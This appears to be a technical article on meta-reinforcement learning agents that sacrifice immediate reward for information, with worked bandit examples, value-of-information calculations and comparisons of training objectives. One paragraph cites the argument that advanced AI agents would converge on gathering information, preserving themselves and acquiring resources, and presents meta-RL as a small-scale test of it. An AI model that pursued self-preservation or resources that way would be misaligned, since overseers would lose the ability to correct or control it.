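# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that give up immediate reward to gather information

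## Meta-reinforcement learning and the idea of paying for information

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains artificial agents to learn new tasks quickly. The agent trains with rewards on many related tasks until it can learn an unfamiliar task of the same kind from a little experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Kitchens have different layouts and pots are hidden in cabinets, so a robot that started from scratch in every home would take far too long to learn and might do damage along the way. Meta-RL would train the robot in many kitchens beforehand, so that it learns how to learn a new one.

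A good method for learning new tasks includes some exploration. A robot cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen has to open drawers to find the knives, even though this delays dinner. Similarly, agents in some meta-RL experiments first take an action that gives less reward than another available action, but whose outcome reveals which task they are in. They appear to be giving up reward to get information, but whether they are depends on why they choose that action. The possible reasons are easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how meta-RL works.

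### Rewards, bandits and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward, without being shown the right action. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that set the field apart. They call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. They also distinguish a situation's reward, which the agent receives immediately, from its value, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. A situation can give no reward and still have a high value because good situations follow it. Without this difference between reward and value, giving up reward for information would never make sense. In most recent systems, a neural network computes the policy, and learning means adjusting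 the network's numerical weights.

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard version with several arms, each of which pays 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know the probabilities and has a fixed number of pulls in which to collect as much as it can. Suppose there are two arms, which pay with probability 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent tries each once. The better arm fails on that first pull one time in ten. If it does and the weaker arm pays, an agent that always picks the arm with the best record so far will never go back to the better one, and it loses 0.3 per pull on average for the rest of the game. An agent that keeps testing both arms until it is certain also wastes pulls.

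The exploration-exploitation trade-off is between taking the action that looks best on present knowledge (exploiting) and trying another action to learn more (exploring). Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that does only one will fail, and they describe the dilemma as unresolved after decades of mathematical work.

In a bandit, the agent's actions don't change the choices it will face next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), they can. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, presents it as the classical formalization of sequential decisions, in which an action affects later situations and, through them, later rewards. A maze is an MDP whose states are positions and whose actions are moves,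 and a bandit is an MDP with only one state. This difference affects how much reward an agent gives up to gather information. A bandit player can get information from a single poor pull, while an agent in a maze may have to walk many unrewarded steps to reach it and then walk back.

### Two loops of learning

Meta-RL nests a fast inner learning loop, which runs within a single task, inside a slow outer loop that runs across tasks. Two 2016 papers, *RL^2* by Duan and colleagues and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, described much the same way of building this, now usually called RL^2 after the first paper.

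Training begins with a task distribution, which is a family of tasks and their probabilities. The experimenter draws one task from it, such as a bandit with freshly chosen arm probabilities, and clears the agent's memory. The agent is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity at one step feeds into the next, so it can retain information about earlier steps. It acts in the task for a set number of steps. If the task consists of several episodes, such as repeated runs through the same maze, the memory carries over between them. The experimenter then draws another task and clears the memory again. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights to increase reward. In the simplest bandit experiment of Wang and colleagues, training covered 20,000 tasks of 100 pulls each.

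Papers on meta-reinforcement learning use "trial" and "episode" in conflicting ways. Duan and colleagues call the agent's whole period in one task a "trial" and each run within it an "episode". Wang and colleagues call the whole period an "episode" and, in their bandit tasks, call a single pull a "trial". Beck and colleagues also call the whole period a "lifetime", which is the least ambiguous of the three terms.

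In this design the weights θ are trained to maximise expected reward over the whole lifetime:

J(θ) = E over tasks [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

The sum runs to the last step of the last episode, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Other objectives leave out the early rewards, which changes how much exploration lowers the total.) The formula has no term for exploration or information.

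Training produces a learner because the weights cannot store the answer, which changes with every lifetime. The best arm in one bandit can be a poor arm in the next. Duan and colleagues argue that, as long as different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in, and so has to use the evidence it has received. If one fixed routine did well in every task of the family, training would give the agent no incentive to go beyond it. The weights can store whatever the tasks have in common, so the resulting fast learner is fitted to that family. Beck and colleagues note that an agent trained on a narrow distribution may therefore do badly on tasks outside it.

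The network receives its last action and last reward as inputs because it needs evidence about the current task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes only to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the weights. In RL^2, the network also receives the reward at the next step, along with the action that earned it. If a network playing a bandit received only its last action and the step number, neither input would depend on which arm is good, so with fixed weights it could do no better than guess. If it received the reward without the action, it would have to reconstruct from memory which arm it had chosen. With both, each step shows it which arm gave which reward. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who trained recurrent networks on prediction problems and gave them, at each step, the correct answer to the previous step.

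Beck and colleagues describe the same set-up more formally as a partially observable problem, one in which part of the true state is hidden. The agent sees its position, last action and last reward, but must infer which task it is in. On this reading, exploration does not have to be added to the agent separately. An action that tells the agent more about the task is worth taking when it raises total reward over the agent's lifetime. The policy that maximizes this reward in expectation, given the task distribution and everything seen so far, is the Bayes-optimal policy.

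To test a trained agent, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights, and let the agent act in newly drawn tasks. Any improvement within a lifetime must then come from the network's changing activity, since nothing else in it can change. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the general procedure, in which the experimenter keeps some tasks out of training, holds fixed whatever the agent learned across tasks, and measures how well that knowledge speeds up learning on the held-out tasks. Freezing the weights also helps identify where an agent learned to gather information. If it takes a low-reward but informative action on the first step of a new task, it can't have learned to do so from rewards in that task, so it must have learned this from earlier tasks.

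Some meta-RL methods adapt by changing the agent's weights instead of relying on memory. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the other standard example in the survey by Beck and colleagues, the outer loop looks for starting weights that need only a step or so of ordinary training, which the inner loop carries out. A MAML agent has to finish whole episodes before it can adapt, whereas a recurrent agent can change its behaviour after a single observation. Recurrent agents are therefore the more natural place to look for a single deliberate choice to give up reward for information.

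### Yardsticks for exploration

Bandit problems have a long-established theory, which provides methods to compare a trained agent against. The usual score is regret, which is the difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of the arm chosen, summed over all pulls.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods score each arm by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for arms tried less often, then pick the arm with the highest score. In the version that Duan and colleagues use, the bonus is c√(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of the current pull, n is how often the agent has tried that arm, and c is a constant that the experimenter tunes. Suppose that after 100 pulls, one arm has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has 0.5 from 10. With c = 1, their scores are about 0.92 and 1.46, so the method picks the second arm.

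Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, keeps a probability for every possible set of arm payoffs. It draws one set according to those probabilities, then acts as if that set were correct. In an MDP, the same method draws a whole environment and follows the best policy for it throughout an episode.

The Gittins index is a number computed for each arm from that arm's record alone. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the game goes on forever, rewards are discounted, and the arms are independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about the others. Duan and colleagues correctly state the theorem for the infinite, discounted case. Wang and colleagues describe the index as optimal for a fixed number of pulls, but there it is only a very good approximation.

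The cruder baselines are greedy choice, which never explores on purpose, and ε-greedy choice, which picks a random arm with small probability ε and otherwise the arm that looks best. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-designed methods, because Duan and colleagues gave Gittins and Thompson sampling the true distribution of tasks and tuned the adjustable methods separately for each setting, while a meta-RL agent has to learn the distribution from samples.

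In their standard forms, UCB and Thompson sampling value an arm only for the reward that arm might itself give. Thompson sampling will therefore never choose an arm that the agent knows is not the best, even if one pull would reveal which arm is. Real decisions often include actions like this, such as checking a map, which gives no reward itself but provides useful information.

### Three explanations and a proposed test

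A trained agent may do something that turns out to be informative. One explanation is that the behaviour is instrumental, meaning the agent seeks the information because acting on it later brings more reward. If so, the behaviour should depend on how useful the information is, and disappear when the information has no further use.

Information-seeking can also be intrinsic, meaning that the agent seeks information whether or not it can use it. Engineers often build this in by adding a bonus for novelty, surprise or learning to the task reward. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) argues that exploration and the pursuit of reward, popularly seen as separate drives, can come from one objective. An agent that tries to make its expected future match a desired distribution of futures, instead of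 simply maximising reward, will seek information as a consequence.

Some intrinsic rewards do not lead an agent to gather much information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Play mode reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps showing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching it. Yet if the reward is the surprise of each observation, and later rewards count for even slightly less than earlier ones, every optimal policy chooses play. By contrast, undiscounted information gain always favours the more informative policy when the number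 of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none of them out in advance.

The remaining explanation is incidental wandering, in which the agent's behaviour reveals information but neither training nor the agent selected it for that reason. The obvious source is random choice. Wang and colleagues, like many others, add a term during training that rewards varied choices. They shrink it to zero by the end of training in their bandit experiments, but keep a small amount throughout in two later experiments. An agent may carry some of that variability into the test. An agent can also gain information while acting greedily. Wang and colleagues built two-armed bandits in which the payoff probabilities of the arms always add up to one, so pulling either arm gives as much information about the other arm as about the one pulled. As they remark, an agent can exploit this structure while always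 choosing the arm it believes to be best. Its choices are informative, but they are not evidence that it was seeking information.

The price of information is the expected immediate reward that an agent gives up by taking an informative action instead of the one with the highest expected immediate reward. When the price is zero, reward-seeking, random exploration and information-seeking all predict much the same behaviour. When it is positive, an agent that only maximises immediate reward will not take the informative action, and one that explores at random will take it only as often as any other low-reward action. The proposal is that an agent is seeking information, rather than finding it by chance, if it reliably accepts a loss for an informative action but does not accept the same loss for an uninformative one.

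An agent that gives up immediate reward for information is not necessarily trying to earn more reward later, because a curious agent will do the same. To tell these motives apart, the experimenter has to vary how useful the information is, for instance by reducing the number of choices that remain or by making the answer useless, and see whether the agent's willingness to give up reward changes. An agent that has misjudged the payoffs may also take the worse action because it believes it is better, not to gain information.

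The question also interests people outside bandit research because of an argument about advanced AI. The argument is that knowing more will usually help an agent whatever its final aim, so very different agents would share the subgoal of gathering information, along with preserving themselves and acquiring resources. An agent that seeks information only for this reason gains nothing from information that could not change its decisions, and gathering information takes time and effort. Meta-RL agents are a convenient small-scale test of the argument because their designers know exactly which reward they trained on, and in the basic set-up that reward includes no bonus for learning.

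## How much an ideal agent should pay for information

Decision theorists worked out how to value information decades before anyone trained a meta-RL agent. Ronald Howard gave a classic treatment in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory" (also in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a decision maker also has to consider what is at stake.

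Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company does not know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal one of the unknowns before the company bids. The value of the information is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's answer minus the expected profit without it.

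Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then bid just below its rival, or not bid if that price would not cover its expected cost. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but the company can do much more with knowledge of the bid. The value of a clairvoyant's answer is an upper limit on what any real investigation of the same question could be worth.

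*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures of the value of information, the increase in expected utility and the highest price a decision maker should pay. The two measures are certain to rank sources of information in the same order across different decisions only if the decision maker is indifferent to risk. A standard reinforcement learning agent is indifferent to risk because it maximises expected total reward, so either measure can be used here.

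Instead of paying a clairvoyant, an agent in a bandit or a maze gives up expected immediate reward to get information. The value of the information is the expected gain in later reward from acting on it. This gain is easy to calculate for Howard's company, which makes only one decision after hearing the clairvoyant's answer. An agent with many steps left might use the information at every one of them and might learn more along the way, so calculating the value requires a model of how the agent's knowledge will change.

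### Making knowledge part of the state

The standard model is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). *VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2019) builds it from an ordinary MDP as follows.

The agent starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each task it might be in. Tasks can differ in their rewards or in how actions change the state. In meta-RL, the prior is the task distribution.

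After each step, the agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each task by the probability that the task would have produced what the agent just saw, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Tasks that could not have produced the observation get probability zero.

Next, the model combines the belief with the agent's physical state to form the hyper-state. The physical state alone is not enough to choose well, since two agents at the same junction of a maze should turn different ways if only one of them knows where the exit is. As *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains, the best policy depends on the agent's past if we look only at the physical state, but not once we add the belief, because the belief already holds everything in the past that matters.

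The agent does not know the true rewards and transitions, so the model averages them over the possible tasks, weighted by the agent's current belief. The result is an ordinary MDP whose states, called hyper-states, include that belief. An action can change the hyper-state by moving the agent, by giving it information about the task, or both.

The objective is the expected reward over the whole horizon. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish the horizon of one episode from that of the BAMDP, which can be longer. An agent maximizing its expected reward over N episodes of H steps has a horizon of N × H steps, and it may accept low reward in the first episode if what it learns improves the later ones.

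Leaving out discounting, the best total an agent can expect with n steps left, in state s and with belief b, is

V(n, s, b) = max over actions a of [ r(s, b, a) + E V(n − 1, s′, b′) ]

where r is the expected immediate reward, s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and E is the average over what the agent might observe. The policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal.

In a bandit the physical state never changes, so we can drop s and rewrite the choice in terms of price and value:

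price(a) = highest expected immediate reward − r(b, a)

value(a) = E V(n − 1, b′) − V(n − 1, b)

The highest immediate reward and V(n − 1, b) are the same whichever arm the agent pulls, so the best arm is the one with the largest value of information minus the immediate reward given up. The value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. It is zero if the agent's best plan would be the same whatever it saw.

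In an MDP an action also moves the agent, so information is only part of what it gains. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) separates the value of opportunity, which is what the current physical state would be worth to an ideal agent that still had its initial beliefs, from the value of information, which is whatever the agent's experience adds to that. Watching television adds to an agent's experience, but the information has no value if it cannot help the agent earn more reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves less to search.

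This is why a Bayes-optimal agent explores only when doing so raises its expected return. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that has just hatched on a weed. Eating the weed gives a certain reward of 21, and crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, so the bush is better only 10% of the time. If future rewards count for nearly as much as present ones, the caterpillar should check the bush, stay if it finds food there, and otherwise return to the weed for good. If future rewards count for much less, it should eat the weed, and may never learn that the bush was better. So an ideal learner does not always end up with the best policy for its task, and stopping early is not in itself a sign of poor exploration.

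*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that even an ideal agent gets less reward on average than one told the task at the start, because it may have to use some actions to find out what the task is.

### Eleven arms and one clue

Wang and colleagues designed a bandit that makes these quantities easy to calculate. It has eleven arms with fixed rewards. One of the first ten is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The target changes from one lifetime to the next. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The agent has five pulls.

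At the start, the agent believes each of the ten arms has a 1/10 chance of being the target. Pulling one of them at random yields an average reward of (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4. The informative arm yields between 0.1 and 1, or 0.55 on average, so the agent gives up an average of 0.85 in immediate reward by pulling it instead.

An agent that pulls the informative arm first knows the target from then on. It expects 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

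An agent that searches blindly tries a new arm on each pull until it finds the target, then stays with it. Its chance of having found the target is 1/10 by the first pull, 2/10 by the second, and so on. Its expected payoffs are 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, which add up to 11.0. Making one blind pull before pulling the informative arm gives about 17.4. Both totals are lower than the expected total from pulling the informative arm first, so the agent should start there, as Wang and colleagues' network learned to do.

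Whether an ideal agent should give up reward to learn which arm is the target depends on how many pulls are left and how much reward the target gives. The table shows the expected total rewards for the original task and for a variant in which the target gives only 1.5. In the variant, a blind pull is worth 1.05 on average, so the reward given up to learn the target falls to 0.50. The "price limit" is the most reward an ideal agent would give up on the first pull to learn the target.

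| Pulls left | Target pays 5: informative arm first | Target pays 5: blind search | Price limit (actual price 0.85) | Target pays 1.5: informative arm first | Target pays 1.5: blind search | Price limit (actual price 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.00 | 8.40 | 5.05 | 4.50 | 1.05 |
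| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 | 10.40 | 6.55 | 5.75 | 1.30 |

The row for two pulls illustrates the calculation. In the original task, an agent that knows the target earns 5 on its last pull, and one that has learned nothing expects 1.4, so the information is worth 3.6. A blind first pull also provides some information. It finds the target one time in ten and otherwise rules out one arm, which raises the expected last payoff by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1.8. The agent should therefore be willing to give up at most 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 to pull the informative arm instead.

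When the target gives a reward of 1.5, the same information is worth only 1.5 − 1.05 = 0.45, so the agent should not give up 0.50 of reward to get it.

### What paying on purpose should look like

An agent that pulled arm 11 first out of habit would also earn 20.55 in the original task. So would an agent that valued the information at a tenth of its true worth, because pulling arm 11 gives up only 0.85 in reward and the information is worth giving up as much as 10.40. Good performance on this task shows that the agent has learned to give up reward for information, but shows little about how it decides. To find that out, the experimenter has to change the task and compare the agent's choices with those of an ideal agent.

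An ideal agent should be willing to give up more immediate reward for information when it has more pulls left. With one pull left, it should give up none, whatever the target is worth, because it will have no chance to use the information. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about whole episodes.

This 2023 tutorial explains that the agent should sacrifice more early reward to learn when more episodes count towards its score, up to a limit. In the original bandit, the most it should sacrifice for information reaches 14.40 with nine pulls left and does not rise with more pulls, because in a long enough game a blind search would find the target anyway.

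Discounting works like a shorter horizon. Wang and colleagues trained their agent with a discount factor of 0.8, at which giving up immediate reward for information still earns far more in the original task (12.36 against 6.81). In the variant where the target's reward is 1.5, an agent with three pulls left should make that trade only if its discount factor is above about 0.75.

An ideal agent should also be willing to give up more reward for information as the target's value rises. With five pulls left, pulling the informative arm first is worthwhile if the target's reward is above 1.18, and with two pulls left, the reward has to be above 1.64. Tests near these thresholds would be much more demanding than the original task, because a small misjudgement would change the agent's choice.

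An agent should not give up any reward for information it cannot use. Suppose the experimenter moved the target at random after every pull, and the agent knew this from training. The clue would then be out of date as soon as the agent had it. Pulling the informative arm first would earn 0.55 + 4 × 1.4 = 6.15, against 7.0 for five blind pulls, so the agent would lose the full 0.85 it gave up on the first pull. For the same reason, an agent should never give up reward for the same clue twice. An agent that seeks information for its own sake might keep doing so in all these cases.

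These predictions assume the agent knows how many pulls are left and what kind of task it is in. An ideal agent is ideal only relative to its prior, so an agent trained only on five-pull games was never rewarded for learning to play a two-pull game.

### Why exact answers are rare

We can solve the eleven-armed bandit by hand because a single pull can give us all the information we need. The general method is backward induction, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes for BAMDPs. It finds the best last action for every hyper-state the agent could reach, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the start.

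The number of hyper-states can make exact planning impractical. In a standard bandit whose arms give rewards of 1 or 0, the agent's belief depends on how many wins and losses it has had on each arm. After 100 pulls of a two-armed bandit, there are 176,851 possible tallies, which a computer can handle easily. With ten arms there are about 5 × 10²¹. The Gittins index avoids this problem, but it requires independent arms, which rules out any bandit with an informative arm.

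Zintgraf and colleagues point out three difficulties in MDPs: the designer usually does not know how to describe the possible tasks mathematically, the exact belief update often takes too much computation, and planning is usually infeasible even with the correct belief. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) considers planning with a tree that branches on every action and every possible observation. The only sure way to find the best first action is to keep growing the tree until one action is provably best.

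*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) reduces computation by estimating the value of each action's information on its own. The paper calls these estimates myopic and leaves computing the true value of information, which requires planning over beliefs, as its hardest open problem. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96 to the company, while knowing them separately is worth 1/96 and 27/96, a total of 28/96. An agent that values each piece of information separately may therefore decline two pieces that would be worth buying together.

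### Why posterior sampling never buys the clue

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. The agent draws one task from its belief and acts as if that task were the true one, so it only has to solve an ordinary MDP.

In the eleven-armed bandit, every possible task has a target arm with a reward of 5 and an informative arm with a reward of at most 1. Thompson sampling draws a possible task and pulls the best arm for it, which is always the target. Wang and colleagues gave Thompson sampling the true prior and found that it never pulled the informative arm and searched the possible targets one after another. Its expected total reward is 11.0, the same as the blind search.

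Posterior sampling never chooses an action for the information it would reveal, because once the agent has drawn a task, it acts as if it knew the task for certain. Better priors, more computing power or a longer game would not change this. The agent does learn, but only from actions that look best in a task it has drawn. If arm 11 were the highest-paying arm in one task out of a hundred, the agent would pull it on about 1% of first pulls, because it might pay well, regardless of what it would reveal.

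The same thing happens when the agent has to move around. The 2023 tutorial describes a robot chef looking for a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The best way to search is to walk along the counter until the stove turns up, resuming from where it left off if it has to return to its starting position. With posterior sampling, the chef picks one possible location per episode and walks straight to it, because a chef who knew the stove was there would do the same.

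A recurrent meta-RL agent does not have this limitation built in. Its policy takes the whole history as input, and it never has to act as if it knows the task. If the training objective is total reward over the agent's lifetime, weights that make the agent pull the informative arm first will get more reward than weights that make it search blindly.

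## Which rewards count in training, and when exploration has a price

Whether an agent gives up reward by exploring depends on which rewards its training counts. Suppose a robot chef spends its first evening in a new kitchen opening every cupboard instead of cooking. If its designers score every evening, the chef gives up the reward for a dinner to learn about the kitchen. If they don't score the first evening, it gives up no reward, even though its behaviour looks the same.

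Beck and colleagues cover both cases with one formula. A lifetime has H episodes, numbered from 0, and G is the discounted reward from one episode. Scoring starts at episode K:

J(θ) = E over tasks [ G_K + G_{K+1} + … + G_{H−1} ]

Rewards from the first K episodes don't count in training, so the agent can explore freely during them. Setting K to 0 gives the cumulative objective, which counts every episode, and a higher K gives the final-episode objective. The choice depends on the application, since some allow a practice period and others need good results from the first step. Beck and colleagues note that free exploration lets an agent take more risks, but wastes training resources when the risks go badly.

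RL^2 (as designed by Duan et al. and Wang et al.) and VariBAD (Zintgraf et al.) use the cumulative objective. MAML uses the final-episode objective, because it scores the agent only after the agent has updated its weights on the data it collected. The later methods DREAM and First-Explore train a separate exploration policy and do not score it on the reward it collects.

### Leaving exploratory rewards out of the update

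Leaving the rewards from exploration out of the training objective does not by itself make an agent explore. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that MAML's training step ignores how the agent's early behaviour affects the data it learns from. An early action that reveals the task is not penalised, but it gets no credit for the reward that follows. Their variant, E-MAML, adds a term that makes early actions more likely when the reward after the update is high, regardless of the reward those actions earned.

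Their other method, E-RL², applies the idea to recurrent agents. The experimenter labels some episodes of each lifetime as exploratory and the rest as exploitation. The network receives every observation and reward from both kinds as input. But when the training algorithm adds up the return for step i, it replaces the exploratory rewards with zero:

R_i = Σ γʲ r_j χ_j, summed over steps j from i to the end of the lifetime

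Here χ is 0 in exploratory episodes and 1 in the others, so an exploratory step gets credit only for reward in later exploitation episodes. During an exploratory episode, the agent gains neither credit nor information by returning to a known source of reward, but trying something unfamiliar may raise the return later.

Stadie and colleagues tested this in Krazy World, a grid with eight types of tile, including goals worth +1, squares that kill the agent and locks that need a key. Tile colours and the effects of the controls can change between worlds. The agent had three exploratory episodes in each new world, and the experimenters reported its results on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² had the best final score. RL² scored poorly, with very high variance, and its agent typically found one goal and then stopped exploring.

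The comparison favours E-RL², because RL² trains for reward in every episode and the test counted only the last two. The experiment also does not show whether RL²'s agent was wrong to stop exploring. Settling for one goal could be sensible if exploring further loses more reward than it gains, and Stadie and colleagues report a human score for Krazy World but not the best possible score. More exploration did not simply mean more reward, since E-MAML's agent was the most thorough at checking every type of tile but earned less than E-RL²'s.

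Language-model researchers now face the same choice. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions using a search engine. Its method, MR-Search, has the model attempt the same question several times. After each answer, the model writes a reflection on it, and later attempts can draw on everything before them. Nobody tells the model whether an answer was right.

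By default, training rewards the answer from every attempt. In an optional variant based on E-RL², the first two of four attempts earn no reward, although the model still sees them. One sentence in the paper says this variant rewards the first attempt, but its formula gives exploratory attempts zero reward. In experiments that Xiao and colleagues call preliminary, the variant lowered accuracy on seven question-answering datasets by 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points. It raised accuracy only on ASearcher, a dataset that needs longer searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%.

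The model may not have lost much reward on its early attempts, because searching widely on the first attempt loses reward only if it leads to a worse answer. Masking removes any such loss of reward, but it also removes the feedback on half of the answers.

Xiao and colleagues also tried setting the discount factor between attempts to zero, which rewards each attempt for its own answer but not for helping later attempts. Training then gives the model no reason to give up reward on one attempt to do better on the next. Average accuracy on the seven datasets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%.

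### Rewarding the information itself

Stadie and colleagues end by hoping for agents that "truly want to explore rather than being forced to explore by mathematical trickery". Another approach is to reward the agent directly for finding something out. *Learning to Explore* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) does this with a method called In-Context Pure Exploration (ICPE). Its example is a doctor who orders tests one after another, wants the right diagnosis from as few as possible, and values the results only as evidence.

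ICPE has two neural networks. The inference network looks at the data so far and gives a probability to each possible answer, such as which arm of a bandit pays best. It learns by comparing its predictions with the true answers, which the designers know during training. The exploration network chooses the next action or decides to stop. Its reward is −1 for each step, and on the last step it also receives

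λ log I(true answer | data)

where I is the probability that the inference network gives to the true answer. This term is zero if the inference network is certain of the right answer and very negative if it has nearly ruled that answer out. Training raises λ when the network is less confident in the truth than the designers require, and lowers it otherwise.

In a bandit, ICPE treats the payoffs only as observations. An arm with a payoff of 5 is no more attractive than one with a payoff of 1, unless it gives the agent more information. Russo and colleagues gave some bandits a "magic" arm, which is never the best arm but whose average payoff encodes which arm is. The agent had to learn the code in training. They made the magic arm's payoffs noisier while making the other arms' payoffs more precise, so the magic arm ranged from a clear clue to a poor one. At every noise level they tested, ICPE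 used close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls.

They then measured regret by letting ICPE identify an arm and play it from then on, and it had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling. The training never counted payoffs, so an agent that pulls the magic arm was not weighing reward now against more reward later, though its payoff record may look that way.

The designer also has to decide what information to reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a bandit in which exactly one arm gives a reward, and an extra action gives no reward but reveals which arm does. The agents try to learn about a "learning target" that their designer chooses. An agent whose target included its future observations as well as its future rewards sought out the revealing action.

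### Charging a fee to see the reward

In Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, the agent pays for information explicitly. It earns reward at every step but sees the amount only if it pays a fixed fee. The idea comes from cases where measuring success is expensive, such as a clinical trial in which the reward is a patient's outcome and finding it out takes medical tests. In a bandit with n pulls, the agent tries to minimise

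Regret = E [ Σ ( μ* − R_t + c Q_t ) ]

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, R_t is the reward on pull t, c is the fee, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it does not.

If the fee is zero, the task is an ordinary bandit. If the fee is far larger than the differences between the arms, the task is close to finding the best arm with as few looks as possible, as in ICPE. For fees in between, the agent has to balance the fees against the reward it loses by choosing worse arms.

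Krueger and colleagues show that an ideal agent at first gives up some reward to observe the rewards from its pulls, then stops observing for good. If observing is not worth the lost reward now, it will not be worth it on the next pull either, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer pulls left in which to use the information.

Thompson sampling doesn't help an agent decide when to stop looking, because it does not account for what a look would reveal. An agent that considers only the next look stops too early, because one observation rarely changes which arm seems best, though ten might. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many looks in a row it would take to change which arm seems best, and have the agent look only if the total fee is small enough compared with the loss it expects from committing now. In tests with 10,000 pulls and fees of 2 and 50,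 this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different fees. Krueger and colleagues designed the rule by hand and did not train a meta-RL agent on the problem.

Some rewards in an MDP are not worth observing if the agent must give up any reward to do so. For example, every chess game begins from the same position, so knowing that position's value cannot help a player choose a move.

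### The informative arm under four scoring rules

We can apply these scoring rules to the bandit of Wang and colleagues, in which arm 11 reveals which of ten other arms gives a reward of 5 instead of 1. The table shows how much reward an agent gives up by pulling arm 11 first, and how well it does compared with the best plan that never uses arm 11. In the version that rewards identification, the agent can pull as often as it likes but must be certain before it names the target. The last row uses a fee of 2.

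| What training counts | Scored reward given up on the first pull | Arm 11 first | Best plan without arm 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pulls | 0.85 | 20.55 | 11.0 |
| All pulls except the first | 0 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| Naming the target, at a cost of 1 per pull | 0 | 1 pull | 5.4 pulls on average |
| All five pulls, with a fee to see each payoff | 2.85 | 18.55 | 7.0 |

An ideal agent pulls arm 11 first under all four rules, so we can't tell from that choice which rule the agent trained on. The conclusions we can draw from the choice depend on the rule.

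If all five pulls count, an agent that reliably pulls arm 11 first accepts a lower immediate reward, which many standard bandit algorithms would not do. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that these algorithms also ignore an arm that gives no reward but reveals what 99 other arms would have given.

If the first pull does not count, the agent loses no reward by choosing arm 11 on that pull. An agent that reliably does so has still learned to pick the informative arm, since a random choice would land on it only one time in eleven. But this does not show that the agent would give up any reward for information. An experimenter could test that by subtracting 100 from arm 11's payoff, leaving the clue readable. An ideal agent trained with the first pull uncounted would still choose arm 11, while one trained on the rewards from all five pulls would not.

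If training rewards identification, the choice shows that the agent has found an efficient test. By design, the agent seeks this information, and only this information, for its own sake, so it would value the answer even if nobody went on to play the bandit.

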